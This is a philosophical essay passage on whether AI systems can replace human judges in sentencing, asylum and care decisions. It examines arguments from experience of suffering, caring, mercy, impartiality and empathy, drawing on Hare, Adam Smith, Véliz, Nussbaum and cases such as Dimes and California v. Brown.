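Even if the doctor had never had her treatment, she could have known that pain is bad, in the way most people know that arsenic is poisonous. Almost everyone she meets says so and pays to avoid it. She could also have learned which pains are worse. If patients who have had both a kidney stone and a broken wrist nearly always say they would rather break the wrist again, she knows the kidney stone is worse without having had either.

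Weizenbaum would not have accepted this. He told Pörksen that there is "a living truth that cannot be put into words", and in his 1976 book he described standing with his wife over their sleeping children and communicating without speaking. Such truths may well exist, but trials and asylum interviews are conducted mostly in words, so a truth that no one can put into words is useful there only if the judge already knows it. The mother cannot explain what leaving her son would be like to a man who has never loved anybody, though she would hardly need to explain it to one with a child of his own.

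Testimony can teach people a lot about suffering, but it works best for general knowledge. Thousands of survivors can tell an asylum officer how terrible torture is, but not whether a particular applicant who speaks in a flat voice is lying. His own testimony cannot settle that, because it is what the officer has to judge, and having been tortured herself would not settle it either.

Few judges have been to prison, and far fewer have been tortured. If knowing how bad an experience is required having had it, almost no human judge would qualify. Even a judge who had served a sentence as a single man of twenty would not qualify to sentence a mother. If any pain at all were enough, having had a toothache would qualify someone to assess torture. A defender of the argument needs a standard between these two, which is hard to state.

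David Hume thought that a man who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade. Many ordinary griefs may be similar, and a woman who has lost her father and her closest friend can probably imagine losing a brother. Torture is harder for a judge to imagine because it is far outside what most people have felt. Her defender can say that she at least has some feeling to start from, while a machine has none. Davis makes a similar point about machines and values when he observes that increasing zero by any factor still leaves zero. But experience can also mislead. A judge who was once in an isolation ward may assume that others feel as she did, whereas one who knows that she has no idea might ask them. Philosophy alone cannot settle whether people who have been through a hardship judge others in it better, and psychologists have run experiments on the question.

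Novels and memoirs can teach a judge facts and can also lead him to give those facts more weight, and only the second depends on feeling. Suppose the judge reads a memoir by a man whose mother went to prison when he was six. He learns that the boy blamed himself for her leaving and stopped sleeping after each visit. The judge might never have thought to ask about these things, but a reader who had never missed anyone could learn them just as well. The book may also remind the judge of being left at boarding school, and that memory gives the facts more weight. A being with no such memories would get only the information. Whether it would decide the case worse depends on whether something else, such as a clear instruction about how much a child's distress should count, could give the facts that weight.

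### Hare on representing another's suffering

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that a person cannot fully represent to himself what another is suffering without becoming averse to suffering it himself if he were in that person's place. If this is right, a judge who really understood what prison would do to the mother could not remain indifferent to it.

In rough outline, Hare argued that suffering includes wanting the suffering to stop, so I do not fully know what yours is like if I leave that wish out. I have to imagine being you, with your wish as well as your sensations, and to think of the person in that position as myself. If I do this properly, I now want not to suffer in the imagined case, as strongly as you want not to suffer in the real one. Hare also held that moral judgements are universal, so if I say something ought to happen to me in your position,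 I must also say it ought to happen to you. Your wish then counts in my moral thinking as if it were my own.

Psychopathy looks like a counterexample. Clinicians use the word for a lasting pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse, and some people who fit the description are skilled at manipulating others. A con man of this kind might phone elderly widows and tell them that their grandson is in hospital. He knows exactly what will frighten them and how long the fear will last, but their fear does not trouble him.

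Hare could reply that the man predicts their fear without fully representing it. If he feels little fear himself, he may be like Mary in her room. This is a fair answer about fear, but Hare cannot give it every time somebody fails to care, because if the only evidence that a person has not fully represented another's suffering is that he remains unmoved, no case could count against the theory.

Physical pain makes a better test. Suppose the confidence man has had a tooth drilled without an anaesthetic, remembers it vividly and dreads a repetition. He shudders when he imagines himself in a victim's place, but he hurts the victim anyway, because the victim is somebody else. This does not refute Hare's claim about representation, since the man does have an aversion to the imagined case in which the pain is his. But he is unwilling to apply the same judgement to himself and the victim. Hare accepted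 that someone could consistently refuse to make moral judgements, and the confidence man may be such a person.

Hare's argument therefore connects understanding with concern only in people who are already willing to think morally. A cruel interrogator may use his own memories of pain to choose the worst thing to do next. Requiring judges to be able to feel would not exclude him, which is one reason other critics of machine judgement emphasise caring more. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, for instance, likens algorithms to "moral zombies", which feel nothing for anyone.

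### Whether present AI systems feel anything

Nobody has established whether present AI systems feel anything. Fuchs-Kittowski is certain that systems such as ChatGPT do not. Davis is more careful, and says that we have no account of the conditions under which a computer would have experiences; none has won general acceptance since. Asking the systems does not help much, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing, much of it by people describing their own pain. A chatbot could therefore describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any. The people who confided in ELIZA show that a convincing conversation is weak evidence too. While the matter remains unknown, the argument can show at most that no one can say an AI system has the knowledge a judge needs, not that the system lacks it. For someone who accepts the other premises, that is a reason to leave the mother's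 sentence to a judge who can certainly feel. The reason is weaker where testimony would supply what the judge needs to know. Finding that a system felt something would not be enough to qualify it, because what it felt might be nothing like missing a child.

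## The argument that judging well requires caring

The confidence man who telephones widows can feel pain and remembers it well, but he lacks concern. Several philosophers and lawyers think a judge without concern could not do the job, however much she knew about suffering. Some say a being that cares about nothing only calculates and does not judge. Others say moral decisions must rest on moral reasons, which only a being that cares can have. Others argue that we notice what matters about a person only if we care, and still others that nobody can show mercy without caring.

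### Reckoning and judgement

In 1979 the American philosopher John Haugeland argued that computers could not understand ordinary language because they "don't give a damn". According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, he thought that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience might diminish or enlarge them. Guilt, shame and embarrassment are such experiences, and some of what people say makes sense only to a listener who can feel them too. Haugeland described an embarrassing incident and argued that anyone who translated the story into German would have to understand why it was embarrassing.

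Understanding shame can matter in an asylum interview too. Suppose the man with the flat voice says that the police held him for two nights, describes the first, and goes straight on to the morning of his release. An examiner who knows what shame is like may guess that he cannot bear to talk about the second night, while someone who has never felt ashamed might record an inconsistency. But language models have learned from many stories about shame, and they can translate an embarrassing anecdote and explain why a torture victim might leave something out. If Haugeland meant that only a vulnerable being could give the right translation, he was wrong. He may still have been right that a computer could give the right answer without caring what happened on the second night.

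The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes *reckoning* from *judgement*. A system reckons when it manipulates symbols, however cleverly, with no commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. Judgement is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation. A system that judged would direct itself towards the world as well as its data. It would distinguish objects from representations of them, and what is actual from what is merely possible or impossible, and it would care about these differences because things would matter to it. Smith did not reserve judgement for human beings, but he saw nothing in the AI methods of the time that would lead to it.

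A clerk might attach the wrong criminal record to the mother's file, one belonging to a woman of the same name who is twenty years older. A judge who looks up and sees a young woman in the dock will stop, because he is sentencing her and not the file. A program could compare the two dates of birth and stop as well, but Smith would say it had only compared one record with another.

Smith uses the word "dispassionate", and the caring he requires is a commitment to getting the world right. A harsh judge can have plenty of that commitment. Such a judge might check every fact in the mother's file twice, then send her to prison for two years without thinking about her son. If Smith's argument works, it excludes computers that only reckon, but it does not show that a judge must be moved by suffering.

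The standard is also hard for people to meet. A magistrate with forty cases to get through may add up the points on a guideline and read out the total, which is reckoning. Smith valued the ideal while knowing that people often fall short of it. Because they do, we cannot settle who should decide from the ideal alone. We would need to know how often human judges meet it, and how much harm they do when they do not. Smith also gave no test for telling which tasks need judgement. Thomas Hobbes thought that reason was "nothing but reckoning", and a strict utilitarian could agree about sentencing, since she thinks the right sentence is the one that leaves the least suffering and the most happiness overall.

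Smith also feared that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they would stop expecting anything more of each other. That fear has become more plausible. Paar (2026) observes in *Justice Not Found* that AI can already present facts, summarise evidence and state the law the way a judge does, though she denies that it can take over a judge's role.

### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser were worried about weapons that choose their own targets. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they imagined a soldier who takes no pleasure in harming people but never sees the harm an act would do as a reason against it. Even if he fought in a just war and obeyed all its rules, most of us would rather send a soldier who took killing seriously. Purves and his colleagues inferred that it matters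 why someone kills as well as whom he kills. They argued that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, however good its targeting software, because it has no beliefs or desires and cannot take anything to be a reason.

A judge could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose he suspends the mother's sentence because a suspended sentence needs less paperwork and he wants to leave early to play golf. The sentence may be the right one, but he has treated her badly. Part of our objection is surely that next week prison may need less paperwork. We may distrust the unmoved soldier for the same reason, since we doubt that he will keep to the rules when nobody is watching. If we could be certain that the judge's sentences would always be correct, we would still object, but less strongly.

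The comparison also makes the critics' case against the machine look stronger than it is, because the golfer has a bad reason, whereas a program that nobody has corrupted has no selfish reason at all. We accept some serious decisions from things that act for no reasons. Governments have used lotteries to choose which young men to conscript, and a lottery can be fair, but nobody claims that a man is chosen because of anything about him. A criminal sentence, however, is meant to respond to what the defendant did and who she is, so choosing it by lottery would be an outrage even if the lottery happened to produce the right sentence.

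Purves and his colleagues were arguing about war. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes a general case that whatever cannot feel cannot be a moral agent. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary exact copy of a person that has no experiences. A moral zombie, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains in its summary of her paper, behaves just as a moral agent would but feels no moral emotion. For algorithms, which she counts as moral zombies, her argument runs roughly as follows:

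1. A moral agent must be autonomous and morally responsible.
2. Both require moral understanding, which comes only from experience of pleasure and pain.
3. Algorithms have no such experience.
4. So algorithms are not moral agents.

The second step depends partly on whether one must have felt pain to know that it is bad, but Véliz also makes a point about valuing. She writes that for an algorithm that feels nothing, values would be "items on a list", perhaps with a number for the weight of each. If an engineer reduced the weight a sentencing program gives a child's welfare from 0.3 to 0.1, the program would send more mothers to prison and would not regret the change. A judge told to give children's welfare less weight might protest or resign. One could build a program that resisted such changes, but resistance alone would not show that it valued children, and most people would not want a court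 to buy such a program.

Human officials often decide without caring, but this doesn't answer Véliz's argument, which is about whether a being can feel, and a bored official can. It does raise the question of how much that ability helps the people they judge. If an official refuses forty asylum claims in a month and feels nothing, her capacity for compassion has done those applicants no good. A defender of Véliz can say that it at least gives the forty-first applicant something to appeal to. His lawyer can show the official photographs of his scars, and she may remember why her job exists.

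Immanuel Kant separated reasons from feelings more sharply. He described a man whose troubles have left him with no sympathy for others, but who helps them anyway because it is his duty. Kant thought that this action had moral worth, and that a kind man who helped because he enjoyed it would deserve praise but not esteem. If he was right, a judge can act for the right reasons without being moved by the defendant's suffering. The judge still needs to grasp that he has a duty to her. Whether something that had never felt anything could grasp this is a separate question from whether it could feel pity.

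Companies and courts are another difficulty. We blame a company for poisoning a river, and we say that a court of three judges has delivered a judgment, although neither the company nor the court has feelings of its own. Véliz could answer that this is shorthand for talking about people who do. A supporter of machine judges might then call the machine's decision shorthand too, since people designed the machine and run it. The cases differ somewhat, because all three judges have heard the appellant's case, whereas the engineers probably don't know who she is.

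One can also deny that present AI systems are moral agents without accepting Véliz's claims about feeling. *Are current AIs moral agents?* rejects her claim that agency requires sentience and argues instead that moral agents must be able to bear responsibility. It examines three leading accounts of responsibility and finds that current systems fail on each. If this is right, an AI's decision may lack someone to answer for it, and a human who signed the decision could fill that role without feeling very much.

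### Learning to see a defendant

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch imagined a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. The woman finds her daughter-in-law noisy and a bit common, but behaves perfectly towards her. After a while she wonders whether she has been snobbish or jealous, and looks again. She gradually comes to see the girl as lively and unaffected. Murdoch thought that the woman had done something morally important by learning to see another person justly, even though her behaviour had not changed.

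Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, applies this idea to courts. We usually see other people as people without trying, as when a father feels his child shiver and reaches for her coat. But some people are harder to see this way. Observers have long assumed that autistic people's movements and expressions are meaningless, and a parent who is not autistic may need years to learn what her autistic child's gestures mean. Van Grunsven thinks that law at its best helps us make this kind of progress.

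She supports Murdoch with a theory of mind called enactivism. Enactivists hold that living things perceive the world from the start in terms of what they need, because they have to keep themselves alive. A hungry animal sees an apple as something to eat. Enactivists therefore reject the computer-like picture of the mind, in which perception delivers neutral facts and some other process then evaluates them. On their account, attention depends on caring, because a being to which nothing mattered would have no reason to pick out one thing rather than another.

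The man with the flat voice fits her account well. An officer who would once have taken him for a liar might learn, from many interviews and some humbling mistakes, to see him as a man keeping his voice level because he could not otherwise finish the story. She must still be ready to find that this applicant is lying. Murdoch called the effort to see people justly an endless task, and van Grunsven warns that anyone with a fixed picture of another person is already misperceiving that person.

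Attention requires interest, but enactivism supports only the claim that something must matter to the observer, not that the person observed must matter. An interrogator may watch a prisoner's face closely and wish him nothing but harm. Van Grunsven makes the stronger claim that perceiving others accurately includes seeing them as beings whose lives matter. On her account, the interrogator sees a great deal about his prisoner but misses the most important thing, which is that the prisoner's life matters.

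Van Grunsven acknowledges that human judges fail at this too. The Americans with Disabilities Act required employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, yet according to a study she cites, employers won 92 per cent of the cases in the following decade. In 1984 Congress tried to make sentencing less arbitrary by taking away much of federal judges' discretion. The resulting grid was so mechanical that officials wrote a computer program to apply it. Van Grunsven thinks this was the wrong remedy, because a judge who meets the defendant may notice that a general category does not fit her, but can do nothing about it without discretion.

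One of her two main worries about AI in court is that it works with quantifiable data and so leaves out whatever can't be quantified. Something similar can happen during design. *A quality of mercy is not trained* (2025) describes a healthcare AI whose designers excluded important ethical considerations through their early decisions about what it would represent. The worry applies more to a risk score based on a questionnaire than to a language model, which can read a whole interview, including remarks that no questionnaire asks about. The model turns those remarks into numbers, but it doesn't have to reduce them to a few categories. It can still miss whatever nobody wrote down, such as how the mother looked when the prosecutor mentioned her son.

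She also worries that a system trained on past rulings will keep deciding cases the same way. If its developers had used the disability cases, it might have learned that employers usually win. Human judges change their minds as they age, and younger judges eventually replace them. Somebody would have to decide when to update the program's values, and people might disagree about how.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave the best-known account of such a judge in *Poetic Justice* (1995). One of her main texts was Dickens's *Hard Times*, in which the schoolmaster Gradgrind asks Sissy Jupe, who has grown up among horses, to define a horse. She cannot, but Gradgrind fully approves of a boy who has memorised the number of its teeth. Nussbaum wanted judges to know the law and the facts, and to imagine other people's lives as novel readers do, but not to follow every feeling. Her model was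 Adam Smith's "judicious spectator", who feels for the people involved but has no personal stake in the outcome.

Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) presents an article in which the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha uses this ideal to assess AI in the courts. She thinks that older AI seems to run against the ideal, but that generative AI, which can mimic some human qualities, might strengthen a judge's imagination. For example, the judge in the mother's case could ask a language model to describe her first month in prison from her son's point of view. The description might include the first school play she misses, which the judge had not considered. But he might also mistake the description for a prediction about a boy whom nobody has interviewed, or get into the habit of using the model instead of his own imagination. Smuha concludes that the effect depends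 on how people design and use the system. Her suggestions include a "frictional" approach, which roughly means that the system should make the judge stop and think instead of making it easy to agree.

Van Grunsven, though a self-described pessimist, tentatively suggests that AI could act as a judge's sparring partner and point out where judges have often failed to see people properly. Dominguez Braswell, herself a judge, is more hopeful in *Invisible Judgments* (2026), an essay published by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers. She thinks AI's real value to judges is in helping them see more, not in saving time. Neither proposal requires the system to care about anyone, because the person using its output is still a judge who can care.

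### Care of the old

In elder care, attention is part of the service as well as a means to a good decision. *In the Hands of Machines?* (Robert and Linda Sparrow, 2006) argued that robots could not meet old people's social and emotional needs, because robots cannot feel anything for them. Even a robot that only cleaned floors might do harm if it replaced a human cleaner who talks to the residents while she works. In some homes, that may be one of the few conversations they have that day. The Sparrows also thought that people want others to care about them, not merely to believe that others do. A lonely man who is happy because he thinks a robot loves him is mistaken about something that matters to him.

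Their argument is about looking after people, which is a different task from choosing a home for someone. A social worker who sees the 84-year-old woman twice does not have to love her. But somebody has to find out what she means when she sits in her kitchen and asks to go home. The person most likely to know has spent many evenings with her and noticed that she stops asking when the radio is on. If machines took over the daily care and detected only falls and missed pills, whoever chose her home would know less about her, even if that person were human and kind.

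The Sparrows' case is weaker where human care is bad. An overworked assistant who washes the woman in silence and hurries to the next room gives her little of what the Sparrows value. Some old people might prefer to be washed by a machine, since it cannot be disgusted and they need not feel embarrassed. But bad care is also a reason to hire more assistants, who would then have time to talk to her.

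### Can mercy be automated?

In "Equity and Mercy" (1993), Nussbaum began with an early Greek idea of justice as restoring a balance. Under this idea, Oedipus must be punished for killing his father even though he didn't recognize him. Aristotle thought that a judge should correct the law where its general wording fits a case badly, and he called this equity. The Roman Stoic Seneca went further, describing a merciful judge who accepts that the defendant did wrong but considers the obstacles she faced, remembers his own faults, and chooses a lighter penalty. Nussbaum compared this judge with the reader of a novel, who follows a character's life from her point of view and stops wanting her to suffer.

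Henderson and Brennan-Marquez follow much the same history, from the early Greek thinker Anaximander to Aristotle and Seneca. They argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible, "even in principle", to automate. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier article, in which they accepted that there could be robot judges once there were robot defendants. If such a robot could judge us because it could also face judgement, it is unclear why it could never be merciful. Brennan-Marquez has since put the point more cautiously, calling the merciful part of judgement "far harder to automate" in a lecture reported in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

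Leniency is easy to automate. A program could halve one in twenty prison sentences, chosen at random. The defendants who benefited would be glad, but this would not be mercy, because the choice would not depend on anything about them.

A better program would reduce the sentence whenever prison would part a young child from his only carer. In *The Compassionate Computer*, Dagan and Baron (2023) think that explicit rules can capture this sort of mercy, which they call "justice mercy", provided it can be reduced to a calculation about proportion. Prison is a harsher punishment for the mother than for a man with no children, so she should get less of it. But if the rule works reliably, she can demand the reduction. The criminologist Norval Morris wrote in 1982, in a passage quoted in *Reviving Mercy* (1989), that mercy "becomes leniency" once it is quantified and institutionalised. One might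 go further and call it justice. According to *Mercy*, a philosophical paper, President Obama shortened the sentence of a drug offender named Jones in 2015 because the punishment did not fit the crime. He was correcting a law that was too harsh, and in principle a program could do the same.

Dagan and Baron's other category is "pure mercy", which departs from justice and is unpredictable. They think a program could learn some of it from examples. It would study thousands of sentences and find patterns in whom judges had spared, including patterns that no judge could have put into words. If judges had been more lenient with defendants who spoke well, the program would be too. But if its developers removed such biases, and it then spared exactly the people whom a wise and merciful judge would have spared, would anything be missing?

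If mercy is leniency out of regard for someone's situation, and regard means concern, then a system without concern cannot show mercy, whatever sentences it issues. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would be right about every such system, but largely because of how mercy is defined. The mother would still go home to her son, but no judge would have looked at what she had done, held it against her and then let her off. *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution* quotes C. S. Lewis's view that pardoning someone means recognising that she is guilty and deserves punishment. On that view, a program that recognises nothing cannot pardon anyone.

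Having a human sign the decision might not fix this. *Justice by Algorithm* describes an imaginary Judge Joe, who always follows the recommendation of an excellent sentencing program. Because he has not considered the reasons for a sentence, he expresses no condemnation when he passes a severe one. By the same reasoning, he shows no mercy when he passes a light one. The mother might thank him, but he would have sent her to prison just as readily if the program had recommended it.

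How much the defendant has lost depends on what she wanted. She may have wanted only to go home, or she may also have wanted a sign that other people had not given up on her, which she could get from a judge's mercy but not from a favourable calculation. Some defendants would rather not owe a judge gratitude. People can also show mercy through a program, much as governments show it by declaring an amnesty for prisoners they will never meet. Legislators who instructed a program to spare sole carers might do so out of real concern for such families, though not for her in particular, because they would not know she existed.

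Some legal theorists think the law would lose nothing without mercy. Gray (2024), who surveys the debate in *Mercy in Context*, quotes Jeffrie Murphy's description of mercy as a vice that comes from "morally dangerous sentimentality". Sceptics object that mercy gives an offender less punishment than she deserves and treats other offenders unequally. A tender-hearted judge may free the mother while a sterner judge sends another mother to prison for doing the same thing. For centuries people saw less conflict between mercy and justice. Tuckness and Parrish (2014) argue that Enlightenment ideas of impartiality and equality set the two against each other. Someone who accepts those ideas might prefer the program that gives every sole carer the same reduction, even though the reduction is only leniency and not mercy.

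Seneca valued mercy partly because he thought that anger makes people punish too much. *In Defense of Pardons* (Henderson 2025) draws on him to argue that we might need pardons even in a system where judge and judged could change places, because people are so prone to anger. This reason for mercy applies less to a sentencing program, which doesn't get angry. But legislators set the penalties it applies, and they may have set them in anger after a notorious murder. The program would then apply those penalties to everyone, and only a person with the power to pardon could decide that someone had suffered enough.

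## The argument that stake and feeling distort judgement

Seneca warned against judges who punish in anger. People who take the fourth position are just as wary of pity, affection and self-interest, since any of these can lead a judge to decide a case on something other than its merits. They want a judge who has nothing to gain and does not decide by how she feels about the parties. Some of them think a machine's indifference is a qualification for judging.

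### Judging one's own cause

Under a very old legal rule, nobody may judge his own cause, and courts enforce it even against judges who behaved well. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a decree by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company it favoured. Nobody supposed that the shares had influenced him. The rule applies even when the sum is small. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a Prohibition-era conviction for possessing alcohol because the village mayor who tried the case collected his costs, twelve dollars, only when he convicted the defendant.

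The stake need not be money. In 1998 the House of Lords ruled that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, was not immune from arrest. It then set aside the ruling because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, was a director of a charity controlled by Amnesty International, which had joined the case against Pinochet.

The company that sells a sentencing program has a stake in its decisions, even though the program itself has none and so seems to satisfy the rule. If a government renews the contract for an asylum program only while the program refuses enough claims, the company is in much the same position as the mayor, and it can adjust the program accordingly.

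### Judges who belong to the group concerned

Litigants have tried to extend the rule to judges who merely have something in common with the other side. In 1974 twelve black plaintiffs were pursuing a class action for race discrimination against a Pennsylvania union and several employers' associations. Leon Higginbotham, a black federal judge, was due to try the case without a jury. The defendants asked him to step aside after he gave a speech to an association of black historians, in which he criticised two recent Supreme Court decisions and said that "we" must make major efforts outside the courts. The defendants took the word "we" as evidence of an emotional attachment to black civil rights.

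In *Commonwealth of Pa. v. Local U. 542, Int. U. of Op. Eng*, Higginbotham (1974) refused to step down from a discrimination case. He held that the statute required facts showing personal bias towards a party, and that a judge's background and associations did not count. He contrasted his own speech with the remarks of a judge in an earlier espionage case, who had said that German-Americans' hearts were "reeking with disloyalty" when the defendants were German-Americans. He also cited Justice Frankfurter, who had helped to draft a labour statute and later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in a leading case on its meaning. If a white scholar could do that, Higginbotham saw no reason why a black judge who had studied the history of racism could not hear a discrimination case.

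He thought the defendants were applying a double standard. Black lawyers had argued race cases before white judges for generations without asking them to withdraw, and no black judge had sat on any of the permanent federal courts until 1949. Disqualifying black judges from such cases would be like agreeing with the slave masters who said that they, but not the slaves, could judge how harsh slavery was. He suspected that the defendants wanted black judges to be "robots who are totally isolated from their racial heritage".

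The next year a woman who had applied for a job at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sued it for sex discrimination, and the firm asked the judge, Constance Baker Motley, to step aside. Motley had spent much of her career representing black people who suffered discrimination, and the firm said she identified strongly with victims of discrimination. In *Blank v. Sullivan & Cromwell*, Motley (1975) replied that if a judge's sex, race or background were enough to disqualify them, "no judge on this court could hear this case", since all of them were lawyers and had a sex. She said the firm had not shown that she had any personal association with the case or interest in it, and added that she had ruled against civil rights plaintiffs before. *Identity Matters*, an article about Motley by the historian Tomiko Brown-Nagin, begins with a senator's testimony from 1966 that Motley's "great humanitarian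 instinct" had never disturbed her judgement on questions of law.

Both judges were ruling on their own impartiality, which the old rule seems to forbid. The statute reduced the danger by requiring them to accept the facts in the other side's affidavits as true and decide only whether those facts were legally sufficient.

The case of Vaughn Walker is harder. In 2010 he struck down California's ban on same-sex marriage, and he later revealed that he had been in a relationship with a man for more than ten years. Supporters of the ban saw a conflict of interest, according to JURIST's *Federal judge refuses to vacate California same-sex marriage ruling* (2011). The California Attorney General's *State Defendants' Opp. to Mot. to Vacate* (2011) acknowledged that he might be able to marry his partner if his judgment became final, so he arguably had a stake in the outcome beyond belonging to the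 group concerned.

Walker had retired, so another judge, Ware (2011), ruled in *Perry et al v. Schwarzenegger et al* that Walker's judgment should stand. As quoted by the American Foundation for Equal Rights, which sponsored the lawsuit, Ware reasoned that a judge need not withdraw just because a case could affect him "in the same way that other members of the general public would be affected". Any other standard would be hard to apply evenly. Supporters of the ban had argued that same-sex marriage would damage marriage as an institution, and if they were right, a judge with a wife also had something at stake.

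The law therefore forbids a judge from having a personal stake, such as Lord Cottenham's shares, but tolerates one he has as a member of the public. This makes the own-cause rule compatible with role-reversibility, which requires only that the judge be exposed to the same laws and procedures as everyone else. The reason for this distinction is partly practical. An American federal judge must withdraw if he owns a single share in a company that is a party, even if it has a million other shareholders. He can sell the share, or a colleague who owns none can take the case. But every judge has a sex, a race and a marital status, so no colleague would be free of the stakes that come with them.

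A machine might seem to be that colleague, because it has no background. Higginbotham and Motley defended themselves by saying that a judge with a background can follow the evidence. If they were right, replacing the judge with a machine removes a smaller danger than the litigants claimed, and also loses whatever the judge had learned from life.

### Firth's ideal observer and Smith's impartial spectator

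The American philosopher Roderick Firth tried to describe a judge whose view nothing distorts. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), he proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and is consistent, disinterested, dispassionate and otherwise normal. It is also "omnipercipient", able to vividly imagine every fact at once, including what each person involved is going through.

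Firth used "disinterested" and "dispassionate" in a narrow sense. The observer does not favour anyone merely for being that particular person, as a father favours his son, and has no emotions, such as jealousy or personal hatred, that single out an individual. It may still have feelings that it would have towards anyone in the same situation. A judge who pities the drug-carrying mother because she reminds him of his sister fails Firth's test, but he would pass if he pitied every sole carer in her position equally.

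The ideal therefore excludes a personal stake but still requires understanding. Being disinterested and dispassionate isn't enough to judge well, since a stone is both. Firth required imagination as well as knowledge because people can know a fact without responding to it. An official may know that a prison term will separate a mother from her son for six months and give it no more thought than the case number.

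The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently, because their upbringings could have taught them to approve of different things. This is a problem for Firth's definition of "right". It also means that when two judges give the same woman different sentences, we cannot assume that either is biased.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that we cannot sense what our brother suffers on the rack, so we have to imagine ourselves in his place, and we then feel a weaker version of his pain. He also knew how unreliable this was. He imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man makes some melancholy remarks and sleeps soundly, but he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Smith said that conscience, not the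 feeble spark of benevolence, stops such a man from sacrificing millions of lives to save his finger. He described conscience as an impartial spectator within us, who reminds us that we are only one of the multitude.

Smith's spectator shares other people's feelings and corrects them, but can also feel something for another person that the person does not feel. Smith's example was someone who has lost his reason and laughs and sings, while onlookers are miserable because they imagine being in his condition with their own minds intact. The daughter of the 84-year-old woman could make the same mistake by picturing herself forgetful and alone in that house and feeling a dread that her mother does not. Lady Hale's test requires her to consider the matter from her mother's point of view instead.

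### The case against empathy

Later writers have extended Smith's worry into a general case against empathy, in the sense of feeling what another person feels. Jesse Prinz, in "Against Empathy" (2011), argued that it is too partial to guide moral judgement, because we feel more of it for people who are near us, resemble us or look appealing. He cited research with mock trials in which defendants who looked sad received lighter sentences and sad victims led to harsher ones. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compared empathy to a spotlight, because it picks out one person and leaves everyone else unseen.

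An experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) shows how this happens. They told students about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment that would ease her pain. The students could move her to the front of the waiting list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her. Nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine her feelings did so, even though they knew about the other children, whose feelings they had not been asked to imagine.

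A sentencing judge who sees the mother and hears about her son does not see the people who would have bought the drugs, or a carer he sentenced last year whose lawyer forgot to mention her children. An asylum officer who relies on empathy will probably feel more for an applicant who weeps than for the man with the flat voice. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago's *How do AI 'judges' compare to human ones?*, Eric Posner described an experiment in which a sympathetic defendant swayed human judges at the margins but did not sway AI models.

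But neither critic recommends a judge who feels nothing. Bloom wants compassion guided by reason, by which he means caring about people without taking on their pain. Prinz believes that moral judgement depends on emotion, but he trusts empathy less than other emotions, including anger, which Seneca condemned. Their argument undermines the idea that a judge should decide by sharing a defendant's feelings. It does not count against concern, or against imagination if the judge imagines everyone involved. Batson's students might have left Sheri where she was on the waiting list if they had pictured each of the other children as carefully.

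### *California v. Brown* and "mere" sympathy

Telling a jury to set its feelings aside is risky when the law also requires it to consider human frailty. A California jury convicted Albert Brown of raping and murdering a fifteen-year-old girl. At sentencing, relatives described his gentle nature, a psychiatrist testified about his shame and fear, and Brown asked for mercy. The judge instructed the jurors not to be swayed by "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice, public opinion or public feeling", and they sentenced him to death.

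The U.S. Supreme Court approved the instruction by five votes to four in *California v. Brown* (1987). Chief Justice Rehnquist argued that a reasonable juror would apply the word "mere" to the whole list and ignore only sympathy that had no basis in the evidence. The dissenters thought jurors might well take the instruction as an order to ignore all sympathy, including any that Brown's own evidence had aroused.

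Justice O'Connor, who voted with the majority, wrote that a death sentence should be a "reasoned moral response" to the defendant's background, character and crime. Her view can be reconciled with *Woodson*, where three justices objected to a law that left no room for compassionate factors. A state must let the sentencer consider a defendant's frailties, but it may require that any sympathy be based on the evidence. Even so, the two of those three justices who were still on the Court split over Brown's case, with Powell joining the majority and Stevens dissenting.

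The distinction is sound, but a juror who has just heard Brown's family testify may not be able to tell how much of her sympathy comes from the evidence and how much from the look on his mother's face. In practice, the instruction will also restrain pity more than horror if her horror at the crime feels like a response to the facts and her pity for the criminal feels like weakness.

### Taking fear out of asylum decisions

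In asylum cases, lawmakers could go further and change the question so that officials no longer have to judge what anybody feels. James Hathaway and William Hicks argued in 2005 that the Refugee Convention already requires this. "Fear" can mean fright or the expectation that something bad will happen, as in "I fear it will rain". They took the Convention to mean the second, so an applicant must show that he faces a real risk but need not be frightened. Courts that also require fright can turn away people in danger who don't feel it because they are brave, numb or too young to understand.

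Niamh Kinchin and Davoud Mougouei (2022) reached a similar conclusion by considering what AI could do in asylum procedures. They thought it showed some promise for gathering and checking facts and for making decisions more consistent. But they thought AI was poor at reading emotions and at allowing for trauma's effects on memory, and that officials also struggle with both. They argued that if governments want to use AI fairly, the test should be objective risk alone.

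This change would help the man with the flat voice, because he would no longer have to seem afraid. A baby could qualify without anyone having to claim that she fears her government. Officials could no longer argue that an applicant who waited four months to claim asylum cannot have been afraid, though they might still use the delay as evidence that he is lying.
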